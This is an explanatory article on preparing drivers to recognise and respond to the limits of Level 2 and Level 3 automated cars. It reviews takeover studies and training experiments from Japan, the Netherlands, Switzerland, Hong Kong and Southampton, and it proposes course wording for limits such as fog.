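# Teaching drivers to recognise what an automated car cannot handle before they drive it

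## What the driver has to do when an automated car reaches its limits

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed for part of a journey. Engineers rank such systems on a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car never needs a driver. The systems in private cars are at Level 3 or below, and all of them sometimes encounter a road, a storm or a broken part that they cannot handle. The driver then has to take control, sometimes within a few seconds. Preparing drivers to do this is the hardest part of pre-drive education, which includes any explanation, training or test that a driver receives before using an automated driving function on a journey.

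### Level 2 and Level 3

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on a large part of the US highway network, but they remain fully responsible for operating the car (Albergotti, *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level*, 2025). A gaze tracker disables the system when they stop watching the road. Ford's BlueCruise and, despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" are also Level 2 systems, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026).

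At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. With Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a driver can check a phone but must be ready to resume control within ten seconds, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). Drive Pilot users may not nap or move their seats, and a camera checks that they are ready to respond, Thubron reported at the US launch in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, drivers of the two Level 3 models that China approved in December 2025 may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt, and the car issues a takeover request if they do.

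Whether a car can be driven hands-free is a poor guide to its level of automation. BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, did not require constant watching and let the driver stream video, but only at up to 60 km/h on motorways and other divided roads. According to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, the Level 2 system that replaces it costs €1,450 instead of about €6,000, drives hands-free on motorways and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. It works at up to 130 km/h, according to S&P Global. The driver has to watch the road constantly when using the Level 2 system, but a buyer who judges by what the car does would probably rank it higher than the Level 3 system and feel entitled to relax more in it.

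Each system is also designed for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, which engineers call its "operational design domain". For Personal Pilot L3, this excluded construction zones, toll plazas, rain, and wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Level 3 trials in Shanghai run only on clear days, at no more than 80 km/h and away from road works, City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* reported. Drivers can see rain and cones, but some conditions are not visible from the driver's seat. The approved Level 3 car from the Chinese maker BAIC also needs a stable network connection and satellite positioning, and its driver has to rely on a blue dashboard light to know that both are present.

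### Which Level 3 cars are still on sale

An ordinary buyer in Europe or the United States can order very few new cars with Level 3 automation, and perhaps none. BMW confirmed in March 2026 that it no longer offers Level 3. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that the facelifted 7 Series still lacked it, that demand was weak and that development was continuing in the background. Mercedes-Benz left its Drive Pilot system out of the S-Class facelift of January 2026, and electrive cited a report that the EQS would lose it too in a facelift planned for October. Dnistran notes in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Drive Pilot had been the only such system for private cars in America. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. S&P Global blames the retreat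 on high cost, narrow operating conditions, weak demand and slow regulation, and notes that the manufacturer carries the liability while Level 3 is active.

China is slowly moving the other way. In February 2026, only the operators of its pilot scheme could drive the two approved models, and consumers could not buy them, according to People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. The Chinese brand Voyah had announced a Level 3 model for that March, so this may have changed. BYD was still testing in December 2026 and spoke of commercial deployment in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Ford and General Motors also give 2028 as the date for their Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), its representatives told WardsAuto.

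So nearly everyone who takes a course today will drive a Level 2 car. Teaching Level 3 still matters for the Level 3 cars already sold, which presumably keep their systems and will pass to second owners, and for any new Level 3 cars that arrive around 2028.

### Three kinds of abnormal situation

An abnormal situation is one in which the driver must act because the system has a fault or the road situation is outside its operating conditions. Sorting these situations by what the driver sees is helpful.

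- A limit the car announces. A car under Drive Pilot is about to leave the motorway, where the system cannot operate. The car issues a takeover request and the driver has ten seconds.
- A limit the car does not detect. Suppose a Level 2 car reaches road works where the old lane markings still show beside the new ones. The software follows the old ones, the car heads for the barrier, and the dashboard looks as it did a minute ago.
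- A fault. A sensor, a computer or a steering motor stops working. In the Level 3 car from the Chinese maker Changan, a backup system takes over if the main controller or the steering fails, then slows the car and stops it. At Level 2 the driver has to be ready to act as the backup.

A fault may come with or without a warning. A silent failure is any failure or exceeded limit that happens without a warning, whatever its cause. Whether there is a warning matters more to the driver than the technical cause.

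### One takeover, step by step

In a takeover, the driver resumes control of the car, whether or not the car has asked them to. Most research is on takeovers that the car requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers in Level 3 driving, and the times below come from that review.

A driver might be reading messages while Drive Pilot steers at 95 km/h, its top speed in Germany, when the car approaches road works and issues a takeover request. The time budget, meaning the time between the request and the moment the driver must be in control, is ten seconds. In that time, the car covers about 264 metres if it does not slow down, and the driver has to do six things.

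1. Leave the secondary task, which is anything a driver does during automated driving that is not driving. The phone goes down and the hands return to the wheel. Two studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that this readiness takes much the same time in different scenarios, possibly because it is close to a reflex.
2. Look at the road. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees of the visual field, so the eyes have to move: the lane ahead, the cones, the mirrors.
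3. Understand the scene. Eyes on the road do not guarantee this. People miss things in plain view, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, link such "looked but failed to see" errors to many crashes, particularly at T-junctions where a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle. The researchers' term for a grasp of what is happening around the car is situation awareness. A review of 34 experiments, *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), lists 23 factors that influence it, from the traffic situation to the task the driver has just left.
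4. Decide whether to act, and how. The right answer may be to brake, to change lanes, or simply to hold the lane and drive on.
5. Brake or steer. Researchers usually stop the clock here, at the first deliberate input: typically a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 percent.
6. Stabilise the car in its lane at a suitable speed before the road works begin.

Steps 1 to 5 make up the takeover time. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At that average, the driver in the example travels 72 metres before making a first input and has another 192 metres to finish. Data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers show a much shorter mean of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably professionals already watching the road. If so, a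 course designer can learn little from that figure about how quickly a customer using a phone would take over.

Three experiments in the review illustrate what affects takeover time. Körber and colleagues (2016) varied traffic and a phone conversation, Li and colleagues (2018) compared age groups, and Yoon and colleagues (2019) varied the warning signal.

| Experiment | Secondary task | Condition | Mean takeover time in seconds (standard deviation) |
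|---|---|---|---|
| Körber and colleagues, younger drivers | None | Light traffic | 2.58 (0.97) |
| Körber and colleagues, younger drivers | None | Dense traffic | 3.52 (1.17) |
| Körber and colleagues, younger drivers | Phone conversation | Dense traffic | 3.66 (1.24) |
| Li and colleagues, younger drivers | Reading | Low urgency | 3.61 (1.79) |
| Li and colleagues, older drivers | Reading | Low urgency | 4.33 (1.84) |
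| Yoon and colleagues, all ages | Watching a video | Visual warning | 2.42 (1.09) |
| Yoon and colleagues, all ages | Watching a video | Visual warning with vibration | 1.88 (0.80) |

Dense traffic added almost a second in the first experiment, far more than the phone conversation did. This fits the list above, because drivers have more to look at and understand. Li and colleagues found an effect of age but Körber and colleagues did not, so a designer should be wary of building a separate course for older drivers on this evidence alone.

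Averages also obscure the drivers who matter most, the few who take much longer than the rest to take over. In one experiment that gave drivers ten seconds to take over, the median was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver needed 6.7. A course could improve its participants' average without making that driver any faster.

Experiments commonly use a time budget of seven seconds, though drivers in one such study still had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended a budget and subtracted the takeover time from it. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the remainder averaged 6.00 seconds. On those figures, more than two thirds of the recommended budget comes after the driver's first input, which is an argument for teaching the manoeuvre as well as the reaction. The ratio is rough because the studies used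 different criteria for recommending a budget.

A takeover request can come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then slowly decline, but they give no measured curve. Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time, though a slower takeover can be calmer. In one experiment, raising the budget from 3 to 11 seconds increased the mean takeover time from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds.

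### Recognising trouble and responding to it

In the Drive Pilot example, the car did part of the driver's work, because the request signalled that something was wrong and when to start responding. The driver then only had to respond quickly and correctly.

The Level 2 car that is following old lane markings does not ask the driver to take over. The driver has to be watching already, notice that the car is steering wrongly or that the road ahead is one it cannot handle, and conclude that the car will not correct itself. Only then can the driver decide what to do and start steering. At 120 km/h the car travels 33 metres during each second of doubt, and an average of 2.72 seconds measured from a warning signal does not show how long that doubt will last. Recognising the problem is the main demand here, and a driver who has only practised reacting to a chime has not practised that.

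Level 2 cars issue some warnings, and a Level 3 car can fail without warning. Training can do little to prepare drivers for a silent Level 3 failure, because they may be reading at the time, as they are allowed to do. Managing that risk is mostly up to the engineers and the backup systems they build.

### Mental models and calibrated trust

A driver's mental model is what they believe about how the system works, what it can do and where it fails, and they use it to predict what the car will do. A driver who thinks the car steers by lane markings will grow suspicious where the markings are worn or doubled, while one who thinks it "sees the road" much as a person does has no reason to. A model can omit a real limit, such as BMW's 3°C limit, include an imaginary one, or be wrong about the driver's own role, as when a person takes hands-free to mean eyes-free. Reciting a list of limits is weak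 evidence of a good model. It is better evidence if the driver can look at a stretch of road and say what the car will do there.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. The same BMW deserved a good deal of trust in a dry motorway jam and none in the rain, so any fixed level of trust would be wrong for part of the journey. Drivers who trust the system too much stop watching a Level 2 car or are slow to believe that anything is wrong, while those who trust it too little take over when there is no need or never switch it on. Even a driver who knows every limit may stop checking after months in which nothing went wrong.

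A course designer therefore has three questions to answer:

- What should drivers know? This covers the level of their own car, what that level requires of them, and enough about its operating conditions to predict trouble.
- What should they be able to do? For a Level 2 car that means above all noticing a problem without a warning. For Level 3 it means getting from a secondary task to a stable car within the time budget.
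- How much should they rely on the car, and in which situations should they stop?

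## Deciding how much to tell drivers about the system's limits

Any course on an automated car has to teach that the driver may need to take control. The designer then decides how much to add. The course can show the takeover request so that drivers recognise it, and it can describe a few or all of the situations in which the car issues one. Each addition takes teaching time and gives drivers more to remember, and some seem far more useful than others.

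Most of the evidence comes from Japan, where researchers at the University of Tsukuba studied driver education for SIP-adus, a government programme on automated driving. In 2016 they asked 2,000 members of the public online whether they knew the term "levels of automated driving". Itoh concluded in *User Education and Training* (2020) that people know nothing about automated driving. In *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition*, Itoh explains that the researchers were concerned that someone without this knowledge might use a Level 3 car without knowing that it can issue a takeover request.

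### Five amounts of information

The Tsukuba team tested this in a driving simulator with 100 people who had never used automated driving. The team split the participants into five groups, each with ten younger drivers (50 or under) and ten older ones (60 or over), and gave each group a different amount of information.

| Group | What the drivers learned before driving |
|---|---|
| No information | The system drives the car on expressways |
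| Possibility only | Also, that in some situations they need to take over |
| Request shown | Also, what the takeover request looks like and that they must take over when it appears |
| Examples | Also, some of the situations, such as the car approaching the exit it is meant to take |
| Full list | Also, every takeover situation they might meet |

The drivers then made eleven trips of two or three minutes each, doing a visual search task while the car drove. The car issued no takeover request on three trips. On the others, it issued requests for reasons that included a junction, a closed lane, missing lane markings and fog. In the junction trip, the system shut down ten seconds after the request and the trip ended five seconds later. The researchers' three scores are based on this timing. Drivers who took over within 10 seconds did so while the car was still driving itself. Those who took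 between 10 and 15 seconds left the car with nobody in control for part of that time. The rest had not taken over when the trip ended.

In *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021) found that teaching drivers typical situations raised the rate of successful takeovers from 55% to 95%. Explaining the takeover request itself cut the response time at the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 52 metres in those 1.86 seconds.

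Zhou and colleagues found that drivers who knew some typical situations took over better than drivers who had heard about all of them, including in critical situations and in situations nobody had explained to them. Perhaps a long list is harder to recall when the chime sounds, or perhaps drivers assume that anything not on it is safe. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way a designer has little reason to read drivers the whole list.

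Two details limit how far this result generalises. The sample example was an approaching exit, and the first request in the experiment came as the car was about to leave the expressway at a junction, so drivers in the examples group had probably just heard about the first situation they met. Age also seems to matter. In Itoh's chart of the younger drivers' success over the eleven trips, one label covers all three groups that had seen the request, whereas each of the older drivers' five groups has its own. If the younger groups performed alike, the examples mostly benefited older drivers, and a picture of the request was nearly enough for younger ones.

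Even the shortest message can be worded well or badly. In a follow-up with about 90 mostly young drivers, the team simulated a Level 2 car whose system failed with no visible cause on the road, and whose display then told the driver to take over. Some drivers had learned beforehand that the system might malfunction, and others that they might have to take over. The second group had their hands on the wheel more than a second sooner. The two sentences describe the same event, but only one of them contains an instruction. (Courses built around the driver's own duties, or responsibility-focused training, take this idea much further.)

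### On a test track, and after the first takeover

Simulated trips carry no risk, so the team repeated the comparison with a real car on a test track. In *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*, Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021) recruited 32 younger drivers (mean age 37.3) and 24 older drivers (mean age 71.1). Half of each age group learned only that they might occasionally have to take control. The other half also learned what the visual and audible alerts were like and heard examples of situations that trigger them. Everyone did a secondary task while the car drove. The younger drivers each faced ten takeover requests and the older drivers nine. At every request, more of the well-informed drivers than the others took over successfully.

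SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education FY 2020 Report* (2021) gives counts for one kind of request, which the car issued because it had trouble receiving its GPS signal. The report describes them only as results of two earlier experiments in the programme. The group sizes are identical to those in the test-track study, so I have taken the counts to be for that study's younger and older drivers.

| Drivers | GPS request | Possibility only | Alerts and examples as well |
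|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | First | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Younger | Second | 4 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Older | First | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Older | Second | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

These differences are very large for a few minutes of explanation. The type of limit probably helps explain them. A driver who looks up at a closed lane can see why the car needs help, but the road looks normal when a GPS signal drops out. Someone who has never seen the alert and doesn't know that GPS matters has no reason to do anything. The counts are therefore most informative about limits that drivers cannot see, such as the network connection that BAIC's Level 3 car needs.

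The well-informed drivers learned about the alerts and the examples together, so the track study can't separate their effects. A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the examples. During the pandemic, the team asked 60 people to drive a simple simulator at home, on a laptop sent by post or in a web browser, and 54 finished. Among those who had read a description of the situations that trigger a request, 21 of 24 took over at the GPS request, compared with 12 of 25 among those who had not.

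In the simulator, Zhou and colleagues found that the advantage of being told more shrank as drivers experienced more requests to take over, but did not vanish. On the GPS figures, the gap between the younger groups narrowed only from 13 drivers to 11, and between the older groups from 7 to 6. The advantage shrinks partly because drivers given little information learn from experience. Experience raised the success rate in some of the simulator groups, though less so among older drivers. Drivers met a closed lane hidden behind another vehicle on the second trip and again on the ninth, and they handled it better the second time, including those who had received the full list. Itoh took this as a reason to let people experience takeovers in a simulator as well as telling them about the system's limits.

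An advantage that is largest at the start still matters a great deal for course design, because an owner's first takeover happens on a public road. The repeated requests also came within a single experiment, so they don't show what drivers remember after six months without a takeover request, which is a problem for refresher teaching.

Some systems could respond to a limit by dropping from Level 3 to Level 2, so that the driver has to start watching the road again. This seems worth telling drivers whose cars do it. SIP-adus reports a simulator test of this change with ten people who were playing a game on a tablet. The five who had seen a slide about the change all watched the road after the car dropped to Level 2, in each of three scenes. Of the five who had not seen the slide, one looked up at the first change and then went back to playing Tetris. Groups of five are too small to prove much,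 but that driver was using a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3, and the slide might have prevented it.

### General education a month before the drive

The explanations so far came shortly before the drive and covered the system the drivers were about to use. A driving school or licensing office doesn't know which car a person will drive, so it can only teach how automated driving works in general.

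The Tsukuba team wrote a modular prototype course of this kind, covering the levels of automation, sensors, operating conditions, the messages a car displays, the situations that lead to a takeover, the law, the driver's role and the danger of relying too much on the system. One group took the course and returned a month later for a simulator experiment, while the other came only for the experiment. Both groups received an explanation of the particular system before driving, so any difference between them is the effect of the general course.

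Itoh measured how often drivers crashed into a stopped vehicle ahead with two Level 3 systems. One was an automated lane keeping system (ALKS), which in 2020 meant a function for slow motorway traffic, and the other was for full speed. The crash rates most likely for ALKS were 0.05 for drivers who had taken the course and 0.13 for those who had not. The rates most likely for the full-speed system were 0.11 and 0.25. The slide's labels seem to pair them this way, and it would make sense for drivers to crash less often at low speed.

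In both cases, the course cut the crash rate a month later by more than half. The slides give no group sizes or statistical test, and if there were twenty drivers in a group, a rate of 0.05 would be a single crash. The drivers who took the course also spent more time thinking about automated driving, and a lesson on another road safety topic might have made people more careful too. Itoh, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Research of Education Methods for Advanced Automated Driving Systems*, write that the simulator work verified the value of general knowledge given in advance, but "suggested" would be safer than "verified".

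SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education FY 2021 Report* (2022) describes a second test, of what the general course should contain, with 40 people who had received no such education. The test varied whether the course included specific examples and whether participants experienced a takeover request during it. The group that received both had the highest success rate in every scene, reaching 90% in the riskiest one, a stopped car ahead. Examples shortened the takeover time in that scene, while experiencing a request had no clear effect of its own. The size of the gain is uncertain because the reported test statistic and effect size are inconsistent.

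The same report includes a web experiment in which, according to the results table, 56% of takeovers succeeded with knowledge of typical situations and 78% without it. The report's written conclusion is the opposite, that this knowledge made takeovers more successful. Only 16 people completed the experiment, so I would not give it much weight, but it is a reason not to treat the Japanese results as entirely consistent.

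### Where reading about the system did not help

In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result. They tested whether the kind of information in an owner's manual gives drivers an accurate mental model. Their 28 participants were in two groups, one of which received specific information about a Level 2 car's capabilities and limits, while the other received none.

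The participants sat in a simulator and watched videos of the car driving through a city. They pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they felt that the car could no longer cope and that they would take back control on a real road. The researchers had used the system descriptions to sort the videos into those that required a takeover and those that did not, so a participant who had fully learned the descriptions could, in principle, have judged every video correctly.

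The information did not appear to help. Participants who had it were no better overall at deciding when to take over and when to rely on the car, and their mental models did not seem to change enough. Teaching can fail because drivers know the limits but do not apply them in traffic, or because they never form a correct picture of the system, and the second seems to have happened here. Boelhouwer and colleagues concluded that manuals may not be enough and that drivers may need support in the car that suits the situation.

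### Why the results differ

The small sample may be part of the explanation, since an experiment with 28 people can easily miss a modest benefit. But something about the task or the teaching must have been different too. The younger half of the test-track study had only 32 people, and the difference at the first GPS request was 2 of 16 against 15 of 16. An effect of that size would have been hard to miss among 28 people.

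The largest difference is that the Japanese cars usually issued a takeover request, while participants in the city video study had to notice the limit themselves. They also had to leave the car alone when it could handle the situation, so pressing the button every time would have scored badly. In the Japanese experiments, a driver who took over at every chime would have done very well.

An experiment by the Tsukuba team supports this explanation. Drivers met ten events, including fog, faded lane markings, heavy snow, a merge and a car cutting in, and twice a traffic cone lay in the lane. The car did not detect the cone, so it issued no request. Before driving, some participants had learned that a request might not come, and others that they had a duty to watch the road. Many drivers in every group failed to respond properly to the cone, although the researchers had expected the first message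 to prepare people better for it. Itoh concluded that drivers need the most specific explanation possible of the objects the car may not detect.

Nobody had told the drivers which objects the car might miss, so this is not quite a fair test of information about silent failures. A driver who knew the car could overlook a traffic cone might have done better. Still, the result shows that a general warning is not enough, even one stating explicitly that the request may not come.

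The amount of information explains less. A manual is more like the full list than a few examples, and the full list worked less well than the examples in the simulator. But in Itoh's chart, younger drivers given the full list are level with the other groups that had seen the request, and above those given less information. Too much detail might have reduced the benefit in the Dutch experiment, but it is unlikely to have removed it.

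The experiment with the traffic cone also compared two ways of describing a limit. Half the drivers learned about functions, for example that the car cannot steer when it cannot detect the lane. The other half learned about scenes, for example that the car cannot steer in bad weather. The researchers expected the scene wording to work only for the scenes it named. They thought that drivers who understood the function, at least young drivers, could work out what would happen in new situations.

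On average across all the events, drivers who had learned about scenes responded sooner to requests than those who had learned about functions. Itoh interpreted this to mean that ordinary people struggle to imagine when "the car cannot see the lane" will apply. Neither wording helped much at the traffic cone, a new situation where the function wording was expected to do better. An engineer who writes a manual naturally describes functions, because that is how the system is built, but the driver needs to know what the road will look like.

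Level 2 drivers most need a description of a visible scene and a test in which that scene appears without a takeover request, but none of these experiments combined the two. Until one does, the designer of a Level 2 course should not expect an explanation alone to produce anything like the Japanese success rates, which come mainly from Level 3 cars and from limits that the car announces.

### Asking drivers to name the cause

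A Swiss experiment came closer to testing recognition directly. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Instructions and Context-Related Information about Limitations*, put 80 people in a simulated Level 3 car for an hour, while they did tasks on a tablet and faced five takeover requests. Half of the drivers first read printed material about the limits of automated vehicles. Half could use a mobile app that gave information about the surroundings during the drive, so some drivers had both, some had one and some had neither. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023) describes the design in more detail.

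After each request to take over, every driver had to find its cause and rate their own awareness of the situation. The five causes were a slope, the lane markings, a rock, rain and a deer. The slope is a better test than the rock or the deer of whether the reading helped. Any driver would brake for an obstacle, with or without automation, but a slope is a reason to take over only if the driver knows that it limits the car.

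Meteier and colleagues describe the results as encouraging for awareness and takeover performance when drivers had both the printed limits and the app, but make no such claim for the printed limits alone. This fits with what Boelhouwer and colleagues suspected about manuals, though the app may have produced most of the benefit. A reasonable guess is that drivers learn from the reading that slopes matter and from the app that they are on one. A course that ends before the drive cannot alert drivers to slopes as they appear, so it has to teach them to recognise slopes for themselves.

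The question "Why did the car want you to take over?" is worth borrowing because it distinguishes drivers who understood the warning from those who only reacted to it. Takeover times don't show this difference, since a driver can respond to a chime in two seconds without knowing why it sounded. The question is also very easy to add to a course.

### One limit, written three ways

Fog is a good limit to practise on, since it was among the events in both of the Tsukuba simulator experiments with a series of different limits. Suppose that a car's camera follows the lane markings and that its maker does not want anyone to use the system when visibility is below 100 metres. (I have made up both the car and the figure.) A course could say any of the following:

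- **A bare warning.** "The system may not work properly in fog."
- **A rule with a threshold.** "Do not use the system when you can see less than 100 metres ahead."
- **A rule with its reason.** "The car steers by the lane markings. If fog hides them from you, it can hide them from the camera too, so steer the car yourself."

The bare warning is the weakest. It usefully names a scene, but it describes the system and doesn't tell the driver what to do. Sentences of that kind delayed drivers by more than a second in the malfunction experiment. The warning also leaves drivers to decide what counts as fog, and most people have driven through a little mist with the system on and had no trouble.

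The threshold fixes that if drivers can apply it. Hardly anyone can judge 100 metres in fog by eye, so the course should turn the number into something they can see. Roadside posts on German motorways stand 50 metres apart, so drivers can check "if you can't see the second post" without taking their eyes off the road. None of these experiments tested thresholds, so the argument for them is practical. Thresholds also don't work for limits that have no natural number, such as worn lane markings.

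Knowing the reason could help drivers in situations that the course never mentions. Someone who knows that the camera needs the markings might also be wary of snow, low sun or spray from a lorry. The Tsukuba researchers hoped their function wording would have this effect, but they did not find it. They did find slower responses, and the third version risks the same by opening with how the camera works. I would keep the reason but limit it to one sentence, after the scene and the action. It also has to be true of the particular car, since a car that relies on other sensors may have trouble in fog for a different reason.

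The evidence therefore favours a mixture, with the scene first:

"In thick fog, you need to steer. If you can't see the second roadside post ahead, take over and switch the system off. The camera may have lost the lane markings."

For a Level 3 car, the course should show the takeover request next to this text and play its sound, because this is the best-supported addition. For a Level 2 car, the course should add that the fog may be the driver's only warning.

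## Training drivers to spot trouble when the car gives no warning

Without a takeover request, drivers have to recognise trouble from the road alone. They need to compare the scene ahead with what the system can handle and act on early signs, because they may have only a second or so to respond once the car visibly goes wrong.

Drivers need to make two separate judgements to spot trouble when the car gives no warning. When a Level 2 car is about to pass a parked van in a town, for example, the driver has to realise that a child could step out from behind the van, and also has to know that the system can't slow down for a child it hasn't detected. A driver who anticipates the child but doesn't know this limit may leave the car to deal with it, while one who knows the limit but doesn't anticipate the child has no reason to think of it at that van.

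*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visible hazards, such as a pedestrian in plain view who crosses against a red light, from hidden ones that the driver has to infer. In one simulated scene, the only clue to a pedestrian was the parked car hiding him, which came into view about 70 metres away. The 48 drivers had all held a licence for at least two years and were familiar with driver assistance systems, but they still took over with about a second less to spare when the hazard was hidden. In 32 of the 218 events analysed, the driver did not take over at all.

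Drivers also have to leave the system on when nothing is wrong, or it is no use. An unnecessary takeover at Level 2 usually does very little harm, so "if in doubt, take over" is sound advice on the road. Lessons have to teach more than that, because a driver who takes over at every bend hasn't learned which bends the system can't handle.

### A recognition exercise, step by step

Courses that teach drivers to recognise an automated car's limits borrow heavily from hazard perception training, in which people look at pictures or videos of the road and point out what might go wrong. In the official British test, for example, candidates watch 14 clips and click when they see a hazard developing. In the courses for automated driving, people look for what might go wrong that the car won't deal with.

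An exercise on faded lane markings could go like this:

1. **Show a scene.** The driver watches half a minute of ordinary dual carriageway. Towards the end, the markings fade and then disappear. Nobody has said that this is the lesson on markings.
2. **Ask for a prediction.** "Can the car handle this road? Why, or why not?" The driver has to answer before learning anything more. The reason matters, because someone who says no on account of the traffic has the right answer by luck.
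3. **Reveal the outcome.** The car drifts towards the next lane, with no warning on the dashboard.
4. **Explain the cue.** The markings were already patchy several seconds earlier, and that was the moment to take the wheel.
5. **Test on a new scene.** The driver now sees a different road where standing water hides the markings, mixed in with roads that the car can handle.

In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (2023), Merriman, Revell and Plant describe an online course they built at the University of Southampton that follows most of these steps. Drivers first read which conditions the system could handle and which clues, such as road signs, would help them anticipate conditions it could not. They then watched 20 clips of 20 to 50 seconds each. After each clip, they rated how reliable the system would be, decided whether it was safe to switch it on, and explained why. Written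 feedback listed the hazards they should have seen and gave the correct answer. The drivers read about the outcome instead of watching it, which makes such a course much cheaper to produce.

### Hazard training and knowledge of the car

If recognition takes two judgements, a course could teach either or both. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles*, a 2024 experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), compared the options. Its 32 participants had held a licence for less than a year, had driven less than 5,000 km in the past year and had never used driver assistance. The researchers divided them into four groups of eight:

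- One group took hazard-prediction training, an existing course that teaches novices in ordinary cars to scan the road for signs of danger.
- One group watched videos about the limits of the driver assistance system.
- One group did both.
- The baseline group learned only how to operate the system.

Everyone then made four drives in a simulator with a Level 2 system. Each drive included a hazard that would cause a collision unless the driver took over, and drivers could predict it from cues on the road. Two of the hazards had a single cue, perhaps something like the parked van above. The other two required the driver to combine several cues. For example, a driver might see a car closing in on a slow lorry ahead and conclude that the car is about to pull out.

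The researchers counted how often drivers took over before the hazard appeared. The group trained in both the system's limits and hazard prediction did so most often, and significantly more often than the baseline group, which had learned only which buttons to press. The group trained only in the system's limits did not clearly do better than the baseline group. The group trained only in hazard prediction took over early least often.

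That last result is surprising, and the researchers say only that the hazard course came from research on manual driving and did not suit drivers with assistance. Perhaps these drivers spotted the hazards and assumed that the car had detected them too. If so, a driving school that adds an automated car to its usual hazard lessons without explaining what the car misses might do harm. But the evidence is limited. Each group of eight drivers faced four hazards, giving only 32 opportunities to act early, and the researchers report significance tests but not the counts.

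The researchers also measured the smallest gap, in seconds, between the car and the vehicle ahead. Drivers given both kinds of training kept a larger gap than the baseline group, whether the hazard had one cue or several. Learning only about the system's limits increased the gap only for single-cue hazards. Knowing the limits may be enough when the danger is fairly obvious, while a more complicated scene also requires skill in reading traffic. Overall, drivers took over early less often for multi-cue hazards than for single-cue ones.

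The case for teaching both is therefore good, but the experiment does not show how much the hazard lessons add to the lessons on limits. The researchers report no significant difference in early takeovers between drivers taught both and drivers taught only about limits. The drivers taught both also reported a higher workload, which the researchers take as a good sign because these drivers were watching the traffic as well as the system. It could also mean that they would find it tiring to keep up for two hours on a motorway.

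### Deciding whether to switch the system on

Drivers first have a chance to recognise trouble when they decide whether to turn the automated system on. Someone who leaves it off in fog won't have to take over in fog. The Southampton researchers concentrated on this decision, which most studies of driver training for automated cars had ignored.

The imaginary system was nominally at Level 4, at which a car can bring itself to a safe stop without the driver's help. It worked on motorways and dual carriageways at 50 to 70 mph, but could not handle heavy rain, snow, fog, bright light, potholes, obstacles, poor lane markings or sharp bends. Drivers could still switch it on in those conditions, and they had to do some monitoring in middling ones such as light rain. Deciding whether to use it was therefore much like the decision facing the owner of a Level 2 car.

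In the online study, 96 drivers read an owner's manual, and half of them also took the video course. The researchers paired drivers across the two groups by age, by how far they felt in control of what happened to them on the road and, where possible, by gender. Everyone judged 20 clips before the training and 20 different ones afterwards.

| Group | Correct answers before (out of 20) | Correct answers after | Change in trust score |
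|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 11.08 | 13.85 | −4.35 |
| Manual and video course | 9.77 | 17.77 | −7.52 |

The video course made a large difference, for example in how drivers judged poor lane markings. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought it safe to use the system on a road with poor markings, often because the traffic was light or the weather was good. Afterwards, 39 of the drivers who took the video course gave the markings as a reason not to use it, compared with 24 of those who only read the manual.

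However, the average score of 17.77 is barely above the 17 that a driver would have scored by learning to answer "no" every time, because only three of the 20 test clips showed a road that suited the system. The training clips had the same split, and Merriman and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on unsuitable roads may be why trust fell. Trust fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A designer who copies the course should include many more roads on which the right answer is "yes".

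In the second study, drivers had to make the decision at the wheel. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, divided 45 drivers into three groups of 15. One group had no training, one read the manual, and one took a package that combined the video course with RUDPA, an acronym for the steps of switching the system on: recognise, understand, decide, prepare, act. Most drivers read the manual in about 15 minutes, while the package took about 45.

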